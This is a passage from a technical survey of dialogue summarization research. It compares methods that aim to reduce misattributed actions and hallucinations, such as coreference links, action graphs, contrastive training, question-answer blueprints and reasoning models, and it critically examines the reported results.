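Hannah's chat mentions four people, so "X called Y" can be filled in with two different names in 4 × 3 = 12 ways, and only "Larry called Betty" is correct. For a meeting of ten people, there would be 90 ways. All 12 versions have perfect entity precision, and drop-prompt, which deletes names that are absent from the source, would change none of them.

The best reply is that a model doesn't choose a pair at random. It also has the chat, and the order of the names may be a further clue. Bayes' rule shows what such a clue is worth. If D is the chat and C the list, the odds that Larry called Betty, and not the reverse, are

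P(Larry called | D, C) / P(Betty called | D, C) = [P(Larry called | D) / P(Betty called | D)] × [P(C | Larry called, D) / P(C | Betty called, D)].

The last ratio measures how much the list changes the odds. Suppose a model is 60% confident from the chat alone that Larry was the caller, and that writers put the caller's name first 80% of the time. A list with Larry before Betty multiplies the odds that Larry called by four, which raises the model's confidence to 86%. A list with Betty first lowers it to 27%. In the training list for Hannah's chat, Betty comes first because the reference summary opens with her phone number, so the order would mislead the model.

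Such clues would still help on average, but only if the list comes from a reference summary. A comprehensive list follows the order of the chat, so it is the same regardless of who called whom. The last ratio is then 1, and the odds don't change. Liu and Chen's counts fit this reasoning, since only oracle lists reduced wrong references on their own, but 50 chats are too few to confirm it.

Models don't make perfect use of a chat, so a list might direct their attention to the right words even if it adds no information. Coreference links and other structure that software derives from the chat might do the same, and unlike a list, they can connect a person to an action.

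### Linking mentions of the same person

The grammar of Amanda's "He called her" already shows who called whom. A model only has to work out that "he" is Larry and "her" is Betty. Liu, Shi and Chen (2021), in *Coreference-Aware Dialogue Summarization*, ran coreference software on the SAMSum chats and gave its results to BART in three ways:

- **Graph network:** they connected each mention of a person to the previous one and added layers that pass information along these connections.
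- **Extra attention layer:** they mixed the vector for each mention with the average vector of all mentions of that person.
- **Replaced attention heads:** an attention head is a part of the encoder that decides how much each word draws on the others. They found two heads whose weights already resembled coreference links and substituted the links themselves.

The attention layer has the simplest formula. If h is the encoder's vector for a mention and a is the average for that person, the new vector is

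h′ = λh + (1 − λ)a,

where λ starts at 0.7. The vector for "he" therefore keeps 70% of its old value and takes the other 30% from the average of "Larry", "he" and "him". When the researchers let training adjust λ, the best model had a value of 0.69.

They then marked four kinds of fault in the summaries of 100 chats:

| Model | Wrong references | Incorrect reasoning | Missing information | Redundant information | Average words |
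|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Base | 22 | 20 | 34 | 26 | 22.7 |
| With graph network | 14 | 16 | 32 | 8 | 19.6 |
| With attention layer | 12 | 9 | 28 | 4 | 21.7 |
| With replaced heads | 14 | 12 | 32 | 12 | 20.5 |

Wrong references fell by 36% to 45%, or 8 to 10 summaries in 100. Length explains little of the drop for the attention layer, whose summaries were only 5% shorter than BART's. Chance is harder to rule out, because the drop from 22 to 12 would fall just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level if the two sets of summaries were independent samples. Comparing the summaries chat by chat would be more sensitive, but Liu and colleagues report only the totals.

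Their printed examples also suggest a lenient standard. In the chat about the wedding of Ivan's brother, BART-Base wrote that Ivan would come to "Eric's wedding". The attention model's summary, which the paper presents as correct, had Eric going to the right wedding but added that he "can't take care of his parents". Eric had only said that his parents might not let him go, and Ivan had offered to "take care of" them, meaning persuade them.

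Wang and colleagues found the opposite when they checked summaries of 150 chats. Coref-BART, a model of this kind, had an error rate about ten percentage points higher than plain BART's. Model size may matter, since Liu and colleagues counted errors only for the small version of BART. A larger version may resolve most of the easy pronouns unaided, in which case coreference software would help less and its mistakes would matter more.

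### Triples of who did what

The researchers behind Multi-view BART tried giving a model the actions as well. Chen and Yang (2021), in *Structure-Aware Abstractive Conversation Summarization via Discourse and Action Graphs*, prepared each chat in three steps:

1. Simple rules replace "I" and "you" with the names of the speaker and of someone speaking nearby. Coreference software supplies names for "he" and "she".
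2. Another program extracts triples of subject, verb and object, such as "Simon, fetch, tissues".
3. A graph connects the parts of each triple, and BART's decoder attends to this graph as well as to the chat.

In the chat that triple comes from, Simon promises to fetch Helen some tissues. The graph should make a model less likely to write that Helen will fetch them.

Chen and Yang also built a discourse graph, which connects whole turns. It has 16 types of link, for example between a question and its answer. Crowd workers rated 100 summaries for factualness on a scale of 1 to 5, with attention to whether actions belonged to the right people:

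| Summary | Factualness |
|---|---|
| BART | 3.90 |
| With discourse graph | 4.11 |
| With action graph | 4.17 |
| With both | 4.19 |
| Human reference | 4.29 |

All three improvements over BART were statistically significant. But the discourse graph, which doesn't record who did what, produced most of the improvement that the action graph did. The triples may have helped for a more general reason, such as drawing attention to important turns. Counting misattributions could have settled this, but the workers gave only overall ratings.

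The extra layers alone don't account for the discourse graph's gain in word overlap. In a control experiment with randomly chosen links, ROUGE-2 was 21.8, barely above BART's 21.7, while the real links raised it to 22.5. Chen and Yang didn't test random links in the action graph or measure how random links affect factualness.

The action graph made much more difference on 45 debates, a kind of conversation the model had not seen in training. It raised ROUGE-2 from 5.0 to 20.6, while the discourse graph raised it only to 5.6. Nobody checked whether these summaries were accurate.

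### Slots with fixed roles

Triples can use any verb, whereas a dialogue state has a fixed set of slots, some of which specify roles. Zhao and colleagues describe a booking conversation that BART summarized with the train's departure and destination reversed. Both places occur in the conversation, so a check for unsupported names would miss the error. A state with separate slots for "departure" and "destination" distinguishes the two places.

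The model has an additional encoder for the state, and at each layer the decoder attends first to the state and then to the conversation. An entry counts as correct only if the value is in the right slot, so swapping the two places produces two errors. Using a predicted state raised this score, but the score covers every kind of slot, and the paper doesn't show how many reversals the state prevented.

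Someone has to define the slots in advance, which is practical when conversations follow a pattern. *Dialogue Inspectional Summarization with Factual Inconsistency Awareness* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) takes a related approach to trials over private loans. Its model receives a label for each speaker's role (judge, plaintiff or defendant). It also learns to predict which of 12 aspects of a case the summary should cover, and which of 14 details, such as the loan amount, are missing from the trial record. A judge can then look up a missing detail in the written evidence.

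The warnings can be wrong. In the paper's main example, the model marks the monthly interest rate as missing, although the plaintiff stated it in court.

### Errors in the tools

Triples could cause a misattribution in Hannah's chat. She writes, "I'd rather you texted him", and replacing the pronouns turns this into "Hannah'd rather Amanda texted Larry". A program could easily extract "Amanda, texted, Larry" from this, although Hannah was only expressing a wish. Amanda's reply, "Just text him", has no subject, so the program might extract nothing from it. The graph would then support BART's mistaken claim that Amanda will text Larry.

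Coreference software also makes mistakes, especially if it was trained on documents. Liu and colleagues found that it sometimes failed to link speakers' names to their pronouns, split the mentions of one person into several groups, or put different speakers in the same group. They combined the output of several models and repaired the groups with rules, which removed only about 19% of the incorrect assignments. Even so, summarization performance was about 10% lower without these repairs.

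One of the remaining errors comes from a dialogue in which Ann congratulates Sue and Julie, and Julie answers, "That's co cute of you, my girl!" The software linked "you" and "my girl" to Julie herself. The coreference model's summary has Ann and Julie congratulating Sue, while BART-Base's correctly has Ann congratulating them both.

People can also disagree about the right answer. In another chat, Derek asks "Filip" for a phone cable and someone labelled Tommy replies. Liu and colleagues plausibly treat the two names as the same person, but nothing in the chat confirms it.

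Chen and Yang used a program to find discourse links, and it had an F1 of 0.775 for whether two turns were connected and 0.557 for the type of connection. They measured this on different conversations, so accuracy on SAMSum could be lower. They don't report accuracy for the triples, which depend on the pronoun rules, the coreference software and the extraction program all being right.

In a recorded meeting, the speaker labels may be wrong before any of these tools run. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) points out that crediting a word to the wrong speaker can attach a commitment to the wrong person, whereas omitting a word only loses information. Coreference software that correctly links "I" to the speaker label would then repeat the wrong attribution.

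### Training on corrupted summaries

A model trained to avoid mix-ups needs no links or triples when it writes a summary. To decide which errors their CONFIT method should target, Tang and colleagues sorted the faults in four models' summaries of 19 chats into eight types. Wrong references (such as "Darlene asked Mohit about the test" when Mohit had asked Darlene) and missing information together made up about 45% of the faults.

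They then made faulty summaries for training in five ways:

- swapping nouns in the reference summary
- swapping verbs in the reference summary
- hiding the numbers and years in a chat and having a model summarize what was left
- deleting 30% of a chat's sentences and summarizing the rest
- hiding references to people and things in a chat, letting BART fill the gaps, and summarizing the result

The correct examples were reference summaries and paraphrases of them produced by machine translation. If c is the decoder's vector for a summary, the added loss for two correct summaries i and j is

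−log [exp(cos(cᵢ, cⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(cos(cᵢ, cₖ))],

where cos measures how similar two vectors are and k runs over the faulty summaries. The loss falls as the correct summaries become more alike and less like the faulty ones.

A "faulty" summary may be accurate but incomplete, such as one of only 70% of a chat, so this loss discourages omissions as well as errors.

CONFIT also trains the model to recognize words from the same speaker, to help it handle words like "I". This requires no extra labelling, because each turn already has a speaker's name.

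Annotators compared the three CONFIT models with ordinary fine-tuned versions on 100 SAMSum chats. Each cell gives the percentage of summaries with the error before and after CONFIT:

| Error | BART | Pegasus | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference | 37 → 17 | 25 → 18 | 46 → 13 |
| Wrong circumstances | 14 → 8 | 16 → 10 | 8 → 9 |
| Wrong object (not a person) | 10 → 6 | 4 → 7 | 2 → 7 |
| Negation | 4 → 1 | 7 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
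| Tense | 2 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 2 → 2 |
| Modality, such as "may" or "should" | 6 → 1 | 3 → 5 | 5 → 8 |
| Missing information | 55 → 44 | 56 → 50 | 63 → 48 |
| Redundant content | 12 → 7 | 7 → 4 | 7 → 4 |

The reductions in wrong references for BART and T5 are too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the reduction for Pegasus could be. The paper's claim that CONFIT reduces all types of factual errors is too strong, since wrong objects and modality errors became slightly more common for both Pegasus and T5.

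The annotators didn't know which model had written each summary. This matters because six of the seven annotators co-wrote the paper. However, the error definitions compare a summary with the reference, which can be wrong. In the paper's version of Hannah's chat, Amanda finally writes "I just texted him", but in the reference she still needs to contact Larry. BART's "Amanda will text Larry" agrees with the reference but contradicts the chat. The annotators also had the chat, so they could have caught such cases.

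On the 20 AMI meetings, wrong references hardly changed, but the average faithfulness rating rose for all three models (from 4.85 to 5.60 out of 10 for BART). BARTScore, an automatic measure, fell for all three. The sample is too small for either result to show much about misattribution.

### Learning from a larger model

Swapping nouns at random often produces odd sentences. Zhu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write the examples instead. For each chat, it wrote three summaries meant to be correct, then changed details in each to make three faulty ones. The faulty summaries were better when the prompt also asked for an explanation of the errors.

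The researchers trained BART, Pegasus and Flan-T5 on this material in three ways. The simplest used only the correct summaries, as additional references. PairContrast added a loss much like CONFIT's. MarginContrast added

max(0, θ + S(best faulty summary) − S(worst correct summary)),

where S is the average log-probability the model gives to each token. The loss disappears only when the worst correct summary scores at least θ higher than the best faulty one.

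There was no human evaluation, so the effect on misattributions, or any other type of error, is unknown. Zhu and colleagues scored the SAMSum summaries with AlignScore, which runs from 0 to 1, and with G-Eval, in which GPT-4 gives a rating up to 5. Each cell shows AlignScore, then G-Eval:

| Training | BART | Pegasus | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human references only | 0.82 / 4.27 | 0.81 / 4.12 | 0.82 / 4.34 |
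| GPT-3.5's correct summaries added | 0.87 / 4.41 | 0.89 / 4.52 | 0.88 / 4.51 |
| MarginContrast | 0.89 / 4.73 | 0.87 / 4.08 | 0.90 / 4.69 |
| PairContrast | 0.91 / 4.69 | 0.89 / 4.47 | 0.91 / 4.74 |

Correct summaries from GPT-3.5 improved both scores for all three models. Faulty summaries brought a further gain for BART and Flan-T5 but not for Pegasus.

The AlignScore figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers also used this metric to choose which version of each model to keep. Its correlation with human labels in Wang's collection of SAMSum errors was only 0.11, compared with 0.54 for G-Eval. It also gave 0.902 to the summary that wrongly says Hannah, instead of Amanda, can't find Betty's number, and 0.907 to the human reference. G-Eval is the better evidence, although its GPT-4 judge may favour summaries that resemble GPT-3.5's.

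Flan-T5 trained with PairContrast on 300 chats scored about the same on AlignScore without human-written summaries (0.89) as with them (0.88). If other measures showed the same result, researchers could avoid the errors in SAMSum's human-written summaries by training without those summaries.

*Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) describes training a summarizer on a larger model's step-by-step reasoning about a conversation with several speakers, not just on its finished summaries, and then training it with rewards. This reasoning could spell out who agreed to do what, which a pair of correct and faulty summaries leaves implicit.

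### Adding missing facts to clinical notes

A knowledge graph, a network of concepts and the relations between them, could in principle help a model keep track of roles. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, used one mainly to find omissions. Their method, Coverage-Directed Revision, starts from a finished draft of a clinical note:

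1. A language model extracts concepts from the transcript, with their relations and the turns that mention them.
2. The model that will revise the note lists the concepts already in the draft.
3. Software marks a concept as missing if its name isn't in the draft and nothing on the list is close enough in meaning.
4. The revising model receives the missing concepts, each with up to two supporting turns, and has to add a sentence for every concept those turns support.

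The method discards the relations after the first step. If a patient mentioned his wife's dizziness, the checklist would contain "dizziness" and the patient's words, and the revising model would still have to infer who was dizzy.

On 45 rehabilitation sessions, the revised notes included more of the claims the therapists had recorded, with recall rising by 1.7 to 7.1 percentage points depending on the models and prompts. Precision fell in every condition, but it penalizes any claim missing from the therapist's notes, even if the patient made it during the session.

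Hossain and colleagues therefore had a language model check the added claims against the transcripts. It found support for 75.0% of the 4,703 claims that three models had added. The rest, roughly nine claims per note, were either unsupported or had evidence that the checking model missed. By comparison, the revisions recovered only about one more of the therapist's own claims per note.

The number of unsupported claims therefore probably rose, unless nearly all of those verdicts were mistaken. The researchers don't report the same check for the original drafts, so it is unclear whether these claims' share of the note rose too. They considered deleting any added claim that the graph didn't support, but the graphs contained only 8% to 15% of the concepts in the therapists' notes, so this would have removed many correct statements.

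## Are a model's own plans more accurate than its summaries?

A model's own plans are probably no more accurate than its summaries. In *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*, Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025) found false statements in a small model's plans about as often as in its summaries. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, leave less out of their summaries of conversations, but the content they include is generally no more accurate.

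### What a plan can fix

An ordinary summarizer decides what to say and how to word it at the same time. Planning separates these decisions, so a model could establish that Larry called Betty before it starts a sentence with "she". A plan is also short enough for a person to check. *Text-Blueprint* (2023) describes a tool that shows users the plan behind a summary and lets them edit the plan to get a new summary.

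The same model writes both the plan and the summary from the same conversation. If it misreads "He called her", the plan may have Amanda calling Betty, and a summary that follows the plan will repeat the mistake. Even the FROST paper warns that planning alone doesn't ensure faithfulness.

A simple formula shows when planning helps. Suppose a share g of a summary's claims come from the plan, and a share q of those are true to the conversation. The model takes its other claims directly from the conversation, and a share r of them are true. If the model copies from the plan without mistakes, the accuracy of the summary is

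gq + (1 − g)r.

If a model's plan is only as accurate as what the model would have written without it, the summary's accuracy stays the same however closely the model follows the plan. Planning improves accuracy only if the plan is more accurate than that, or if someone corrects the plan.

### Questions and answers as a plan

Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, replaced FROST's entity chains with lists of questions and answers, which they call blueprints. A blueprint for Hannah's chat could include "Who called Betty? Larry", which records who did what as well as the names. Software makes the training blueprints from the reference summaries:

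1. It finds the names and noun phrases in a summary, and a language model writes a question for each one.
2. A question-answering check removes any pair whose question leads to a different answer.
3. The software splits the summary into short statements and keeps at most one pair for each, preferring answers near the end of the statement, where new information usually comes.
4. It removes pairs that overlap with others and puts the rest in the order of the summary.

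For a short text about the Shelby Mustang, a sports car, this process reduced 18 pairs to four.

Narayan and colleagues then fine-tuned LongT5, a model designed for long inputs, to use blueprints in several ways. They tested it on SummScreen's television transcripts, among other texts. They used an entailment model to check whether the transcript supported each sentence of a summary. The table also shows how well questions based on the reference could be answered from the summaries.

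| What the model writes | Supported sentences (%) | Answers to reference questions (F1) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 8.4 | 7.6 | 31.2 |
| Blueprint in one stage, summary in another | 1.2 | 2.7 | 19.1 |
| Whole blueprint, then summary | 8.5 | 6.1 | 28.2 |
| Answers without questions, then summary | 9.6 | 7.1 | 31.9 |
| A few pairs, then one sentence, and so on | 20.8 | 7.6 | 29.9 |
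| The same, without pairs the transcript can't answer | 24.1 | 6.4 | 28.1 |
| The same, with one pair per sentence | 24.8 | 6.6 | 27.9 |

Writing the whole blueprint first made almost no difference to accuracy. It also left little room for the summary, because a SummScreen blueprint averages 28 question-answer pairs. The two-stage version did much worse than using no plan, which Narayan and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of its blueprints.

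Planning one sentence at a time more than doubled the share of supported sentences. This is the best result for blueprints on dialogue, but the questions and answers may not be the reason for it, because the researchers did not test a model that wrote one sentence at a time without a plan. Simpler sentences may also explain part of the gain, since the entailment model has less to reject in a sentence with a single fact. Limiting each sentence to one question-answer pair worked as well as deleting unanswerable pairs, although it involved no check on accuracy.

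The scores are very low for every version. LongT5 processed at most 4,096 tokens of transcripts that average about 8,000 words, so much of its output about later events may have been guesswork. The entailment model could also reject a correct sentence that combined facts from distant scenes, because it processed long transcripts in pieces and checked for support in one piece at a time. Its scores agreed well with human ratings in an earlier collection, but those ratings were of news summaries.

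A plan made only of answers has the same weakness as a list of names. In an episode of *CSI*, a man who ate himself to death had been at a restaurant called Aunt Jackpot's Pretzels. The summary from the model that planned with answers alone said that the investigation "leads to Jackpot's pretzels as the killer".

Full question-answer pairs make such errors easier to spot, but the automatic check might still miss them. Narayan and colleagues describe removing pairs whose questions the source can't answer. "Who called Betty? Amanda" might pass that check, because Hannah's chat answers the question, but with a different name.

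Annotators compared the SummScreen summaries with the references rather than the transcripts, which Narayan and colleagues considered too long to expect anyone to read. They ranked the sentence-by-sentence model best 44% of the time and the model without a plan 42% of the time. They found that the sentence-by-sentence summaries omitted 12% of the pairs in their blueprints and contradicted 3%. This suggests that the model followed its plans well, but it doesn't show that the plans were accurate.

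### Checking the plans themselves

Grenander and colleagues checked the plans. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on SummScreen and on SQuALITY, a collection of short stories with summaries by skilled writers. The plans were question-answer blueprints, event plans or a combination of the two. An event plan is a numbered list of short sentences, such as "Gravgak knocks Linden unconscious". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, wrote the training event plans from the reference summaries.

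Some versions of Phi wrote a plan and then a summary. Others learned to write plans and summaries as separate tasks, so they produced a summary without first writing a plan. Two of the researchers read five SQuALITY stories, divided each model's summaries into short claims and checked them against the story:

| Type of plan | Plan before summary? | Claims supported | Key events covered | Plan points in summary |
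|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 75.3% | 46.8% | – |
| Questions and answers | Yes | 68.0% | 36.8% | 70.0% |
| Questions and answers | No, separate task | 78.4% | 56.4% | 14.0% |
| Events | Yes | 74.1% | 43.2% | 91.7% |
| Events | No, separate task | 74.2% | 57.0% | 71.9% |
| Both | Yes | 71.3% | 37.7% | 97.8% |
| Both | No, separate task | 77.4% | 64.1% | 64.8% |
| Events, from Claude | Supplied | 84.6% | 74.2% | 87.8% |

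All three versions that planned first were slightly less faithful than the version without a plan, though five stories are too few to show that planning reduced faithfulness. The summaries included 92% of the points in the event plans, so a failure to follow the plan can't explain the lack of improvement. Grenander and colleagues conclude that the plans were as likely to contain hallucinations as the summaries. Their tables give no error rate for the plans, but the formula would predict equal accuracy from these results.

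When Phi used Claude's event plans instead of its own, faithfulness rose by about 10 percentage points to 84.6%, and coverage rose by about 31 points to 74.2%. These scores were 6 and 10 points above those of the next-best versions.

The experiment shows that a better plan can lead to a better summary, but the supplied plans were oracle plans based on the reference summaries. Supplying a plan also left more space for the summary, because Phi's own plans and summaries shared a limit of 768 tokens, and the model sometimes used most of it on the plan. The extra space may explain much of the improvement in coverage.

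Accurate plans did not prevent all errors. In Claude's SQuALITY plans, 98% of the points agreed with the reference summaries, yet 15% of the claims in Phi's summaries were still false. If 74% of the claims from outside the plan were true, as in summaries based on Phi's own event plans, the formula implies that only about 43% of the claims came from the plan. This rough estimate is plausible for a plan of short sentences meant to leave out details. Grenander and colleagues also saw the model follow the plan and then add invented content.

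Nobody checked the summaries of television dialogue by hand, so the human evaluation covers only stories. On SummScreen, AlignScore was 45.3 without a plan and between 45.9 and 49.2 with one. Phi scored highest on all three automatic measures of faithfulness when it wrote a question-answer plan first. But the summaries were very short, and Grenander and colleagues suspect that this inflated one of the scores.

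The results also don't rule out a benefit from planning one sentence at a time. The researchers tried this with event plans and dropped it after it scored poorly. They reported no test of it with question-and-answer plans, the combination that had done best for Narayan and colleagues.

### Is reasoning a kind of plan?

A reasoning model may list facts, consider what matters and draft a response before it answers. *Reasoning or Not?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. In a SAMSum chat, Oli reports a car accident, Pavel says nobody died, and Katie is relieved. R1 went through the messages, noted the location, the absence of deaths and Katie's reaction, and drafted a summary before writing the final one. This reasoning is similar to a CODS sketch, but it is in ordinary sentences and has no fixed format.

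However, a model can find and correct mistakes in its draft while reasoning, whereas a model like CODS writes its sketch once and then writes the summary.

A model's answer also doesn't always depend on the reasoning it writes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 recent models on judging sentiment and solving arithmetic problems. For general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the written steps were necessary for the answer. The answers of R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, depended more on their written steps.

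Mistakes in the reasoning may not reach the answer either. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that, when answering questions about a text, small reasoning models made more unsupported claims in their reasoning than in their answers. If the same is true of summarization, a model's reasoning, used as a plan, would be less accurate than the finished summary.

Users can read and edit a blueprint, but commercial models restrict access to their internal reasoning (Yuan and Zhang, 2025, *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*).

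### More complete but no more faithful

The largest comparison on conversations is OmniCSEval, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues. It has 1,800 conversations from 13 datasets, with 300 each from everyday chat, media interviews, screenplays, customer service, healthcare and meetings. The conversations range from 128 to about 32,000 tokens. Zhou and colleagues gave 28 models the same short instruction to summarize them.

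To measure completeness, Zhou and colleagues compiled 27,631 key facts that summaries should include. Gemini 3 Pro proposed the facts and then reviewed its own list, and four of the researchers reconsidered those it had rejected. DeepSeek-V3.2 checked how many key facts each summary contained and what share of the summary's own facts the conversation supported. Its balanced accuracy at judging whether the conversation supported a fact was 87.1% on 2,625 facts labelled by students.

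The table compares models with and without reasoning. GPT-5 and GPT-4o are different generations, so reasoning is not the only difference between them.

| Models | Completeness, without → with reasoning | Faithfulness, all conversations | Faithfulness, everyday chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 60.1 → 71.7 | 96.2 → 95.7 | 93.5 → 93.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 59.8 → 68.9 | 95.3 → 93.9 | 91.7 → 90.2 |
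| GLM-4.6 | 57.3 → 61.7 | 95.5 → 95.5 | 92.8 → 92.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.2 → 60.0 | 94.2 → 93.8 | 90.7 → 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.9 → 56.8 | 92.9 → 92.6 | 90.2 → 89.9 |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 59.6 → 81.7 | 96.3 → 96.4 | 93.9 → 93.1 |

Reasoning improved completeness in every pair but did not noticeably improve faithfulness in any. Faithfulness fell most for Qwen3-235B, whose share of unsupported facts rose from 4.7% to 6.1%. The difference between R1 and V3 is much smaller. It is statistically significant, but a slight bias in the judge, V3.2, could explain it, for example if V3.2 tends to reject reasonable inferences and R1 makes more of them.

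These percentages are per fact, so a summary with more facts can still contain more errors.

Summaries of everyday chat were the least faithful for 25 of the 28 models. GPT-4o scored highest on chat, at 93.9%, while most models scored above 96% on meetings. This is surprising because chats are much shorter and have fewer speakers. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the informal, open-ended nature of chat. Models may also be guessing at what friends leave unsaid. The study doesn't sort errors by type, so it can't show whether such guesses or misattributions were responsible.

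Longer reasoning didn't reliably improve the summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.6 wrote much more reasoning than GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but their summaries were less complete and less faithful. Some models reasoned at greater length about simple conversations than about complicated ones.

### Other comparisons, and newer models

Jin and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about reasoning. They compared three reasoning models (o1, R1 and QwQ-32B) with three that don't write out their reasoning (GPT-4o, V3 and Qwen2.5-32B). On SAMSum and DialogSum, the summaries from the models without reasoning shared more words with the references. On SAMSum, for example, R1's ROUGE-2 was 17.5, compared with 20.9 for V3.

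Zhou and colleagues also had language models rank summaries of 100 SAMSum chats for consistency. V3 ranked above R1, and Qwen2.5 above QwQ, while o1 and GPT-4o were about equal. But the judges were V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, which were also the models being compared with the reasoning models, so they may have favoured their own summaries. They were also instructed to rank summaries by agreement with the reference, so they could have penalized true statements that the reference left out. Zhou and colleagues' check of individual facts is better evidence, and there R1 scored slightly higher than V3 on everyday chat.

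Jin and colleagues' example of a reasoning error is also unconvincing. They mark R1's statement that Oli tried to get to the Circle Mall as a possible hallucination, but Oli writes exactly that in the chat. R1's summary is longer than V3's because it includes Katie's relief and who said what, but it is no less accurate.

The researchers also had three language models rate R1's reasoning on those 100 chats. Most of the ratings for relevance and logical validity were 4 or 5 out of 5, while the ratings for depth and usefulness were lower and more varied. Better reasoning was only weakly related to better summaries, and most of the correlations were not statistically significant. This could mean the summaries didn't depend much on the reasoning.

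Yuan and Zhang's results are more favourable to reasoning models. On 100 texts from each of eight datasets, including SAMSum, GPT-5 had the best average scores on two automatic measures of faithfulness. Human raters gave it 4.42 out of 5 for faithfulness, the highest of five systems. This seems to conflict with OmniCSEval, but Yuan and Zhang's main model without reasoning was GPT-4.1. In OmniCSEval, GPT-5 also scored higher than GPT-4.1 (96.4% to 95.2%) but was level with GPT-4o. Whether GPT-5 appears to benefit from reasoning therefore depends on which older model it is compared with.

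Yuan and Zhang also tested written plans with GPT-4.1. In one method, the model first wrote down the text's subject, its purpose, a suitable style and the important information. In another, it wrote questions about the text and answered them before summarizing. Neither method produced especially faithful summaries, with average AlignScores of about 60 to 62 out of 100. A plain instruction scored above average. People did not rate the summaries from these two methods, so the evidence is weaker than for GPT-5.

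The same model's summaries sometimes scored worse when it reasoned more. Raising GPT-5's reasoning setting lowered its AlignScore on how-to guides, research papers and tables. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with a moderate amount of reasoning. Its AlignScore on news was 0.49 with no reasoning, 0.62 with a budget of 256 tokens and 0.53 with 1,024. Neither experiment included dialogue.

The models in OmniCSEval date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on questions about artificial worlds whose facts were known. With extended reasoning, Sonnet's error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.1% on questions it could answer by reading carefully, but rose from 19.7% to 24.0% on questions about cause and effect, which required it to work out what would happen. Opus showed the same pattern. The paper suggests that longer reasoning gives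 a model more chances to invent plausible steps.

If this pattern holds for conversations, reasoning could help a model identify who called Betty but also lead it to guess at things the speakers never said, and total error rates would not show either effect.

Training could make reasoning more useful for summaries. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* reports that a model trained to reason about a chat before summarizing it made clear gains in faithfulness on SAMSum, as measured by an automatic detector. The training also rewarded faithful summaries directly, so the gains may not come from the reasoning. One part of the reward was a GPT-4-based score that gave 30% of its weight to capturing implied attitudes and motives and only 20% to avoiding false claims. This weighting could encourage guesses that other researchers count as errors.

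### Plans with a fixed structure

People can also set a plan's structure in advance, so the model only has to fill it in. Clinical notes suit this approach because they often have standard sections: what the patient reports (subjective), what the clinician observes (objective), and the assessment and treatment plan. With fixed sections, the model has to address the patient's symptoms, although it can still get them wrong.

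Dkhissi, Vielzeuf and colleagues (2026), in *JYVA at BeTraC*, built this structure into a system that writes notes directly from recordings of doctors and patients. It has 96 "queries", 32 each for the subjective section, the objective section, and the assessment and treatment plan. Each query is a vector trained to extract information for its section from the audio, rather than a written question like those in a blueprint. The language model receives the 96 results before the rest of the audio and then writes the note.

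The system came fourth in the lightweight track of a competition. Dkhissi and colleagues also counted the conversations whose notes had at least one apparent hallucination, repetition or formatting fault:

| Version | Notes with a fault |
|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% |
| With limits on repetition and length | 60.5% |
| With fine-tuning as well | 15.5% |
| With section queries as well | 7.5% |

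Fine-tuning brought the largest improvement, and the section queries then halved the remaining error rate. But adding the queries also required an extra training stage in which the system learned to list the medical concepts in each reference note. The researchers did not test the same number of queries without assigning them to sections, so the second improvement may not have come from the fixed structure.

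A program counted the faults by flagging claims and numbers that shared too few words with the conversation and the reference note. It could catch an invented blood pressure reading, but it would probably miss a note that said the patient was dizzy when it was his wife, because the same words occur in the conversation. It could also accept a claim that appeared only in the reference note. The competition's organizers also had a language model judge the notes, and the system had one of the better results for hallucination. Dkhissi and colleagues report no human check of either result.
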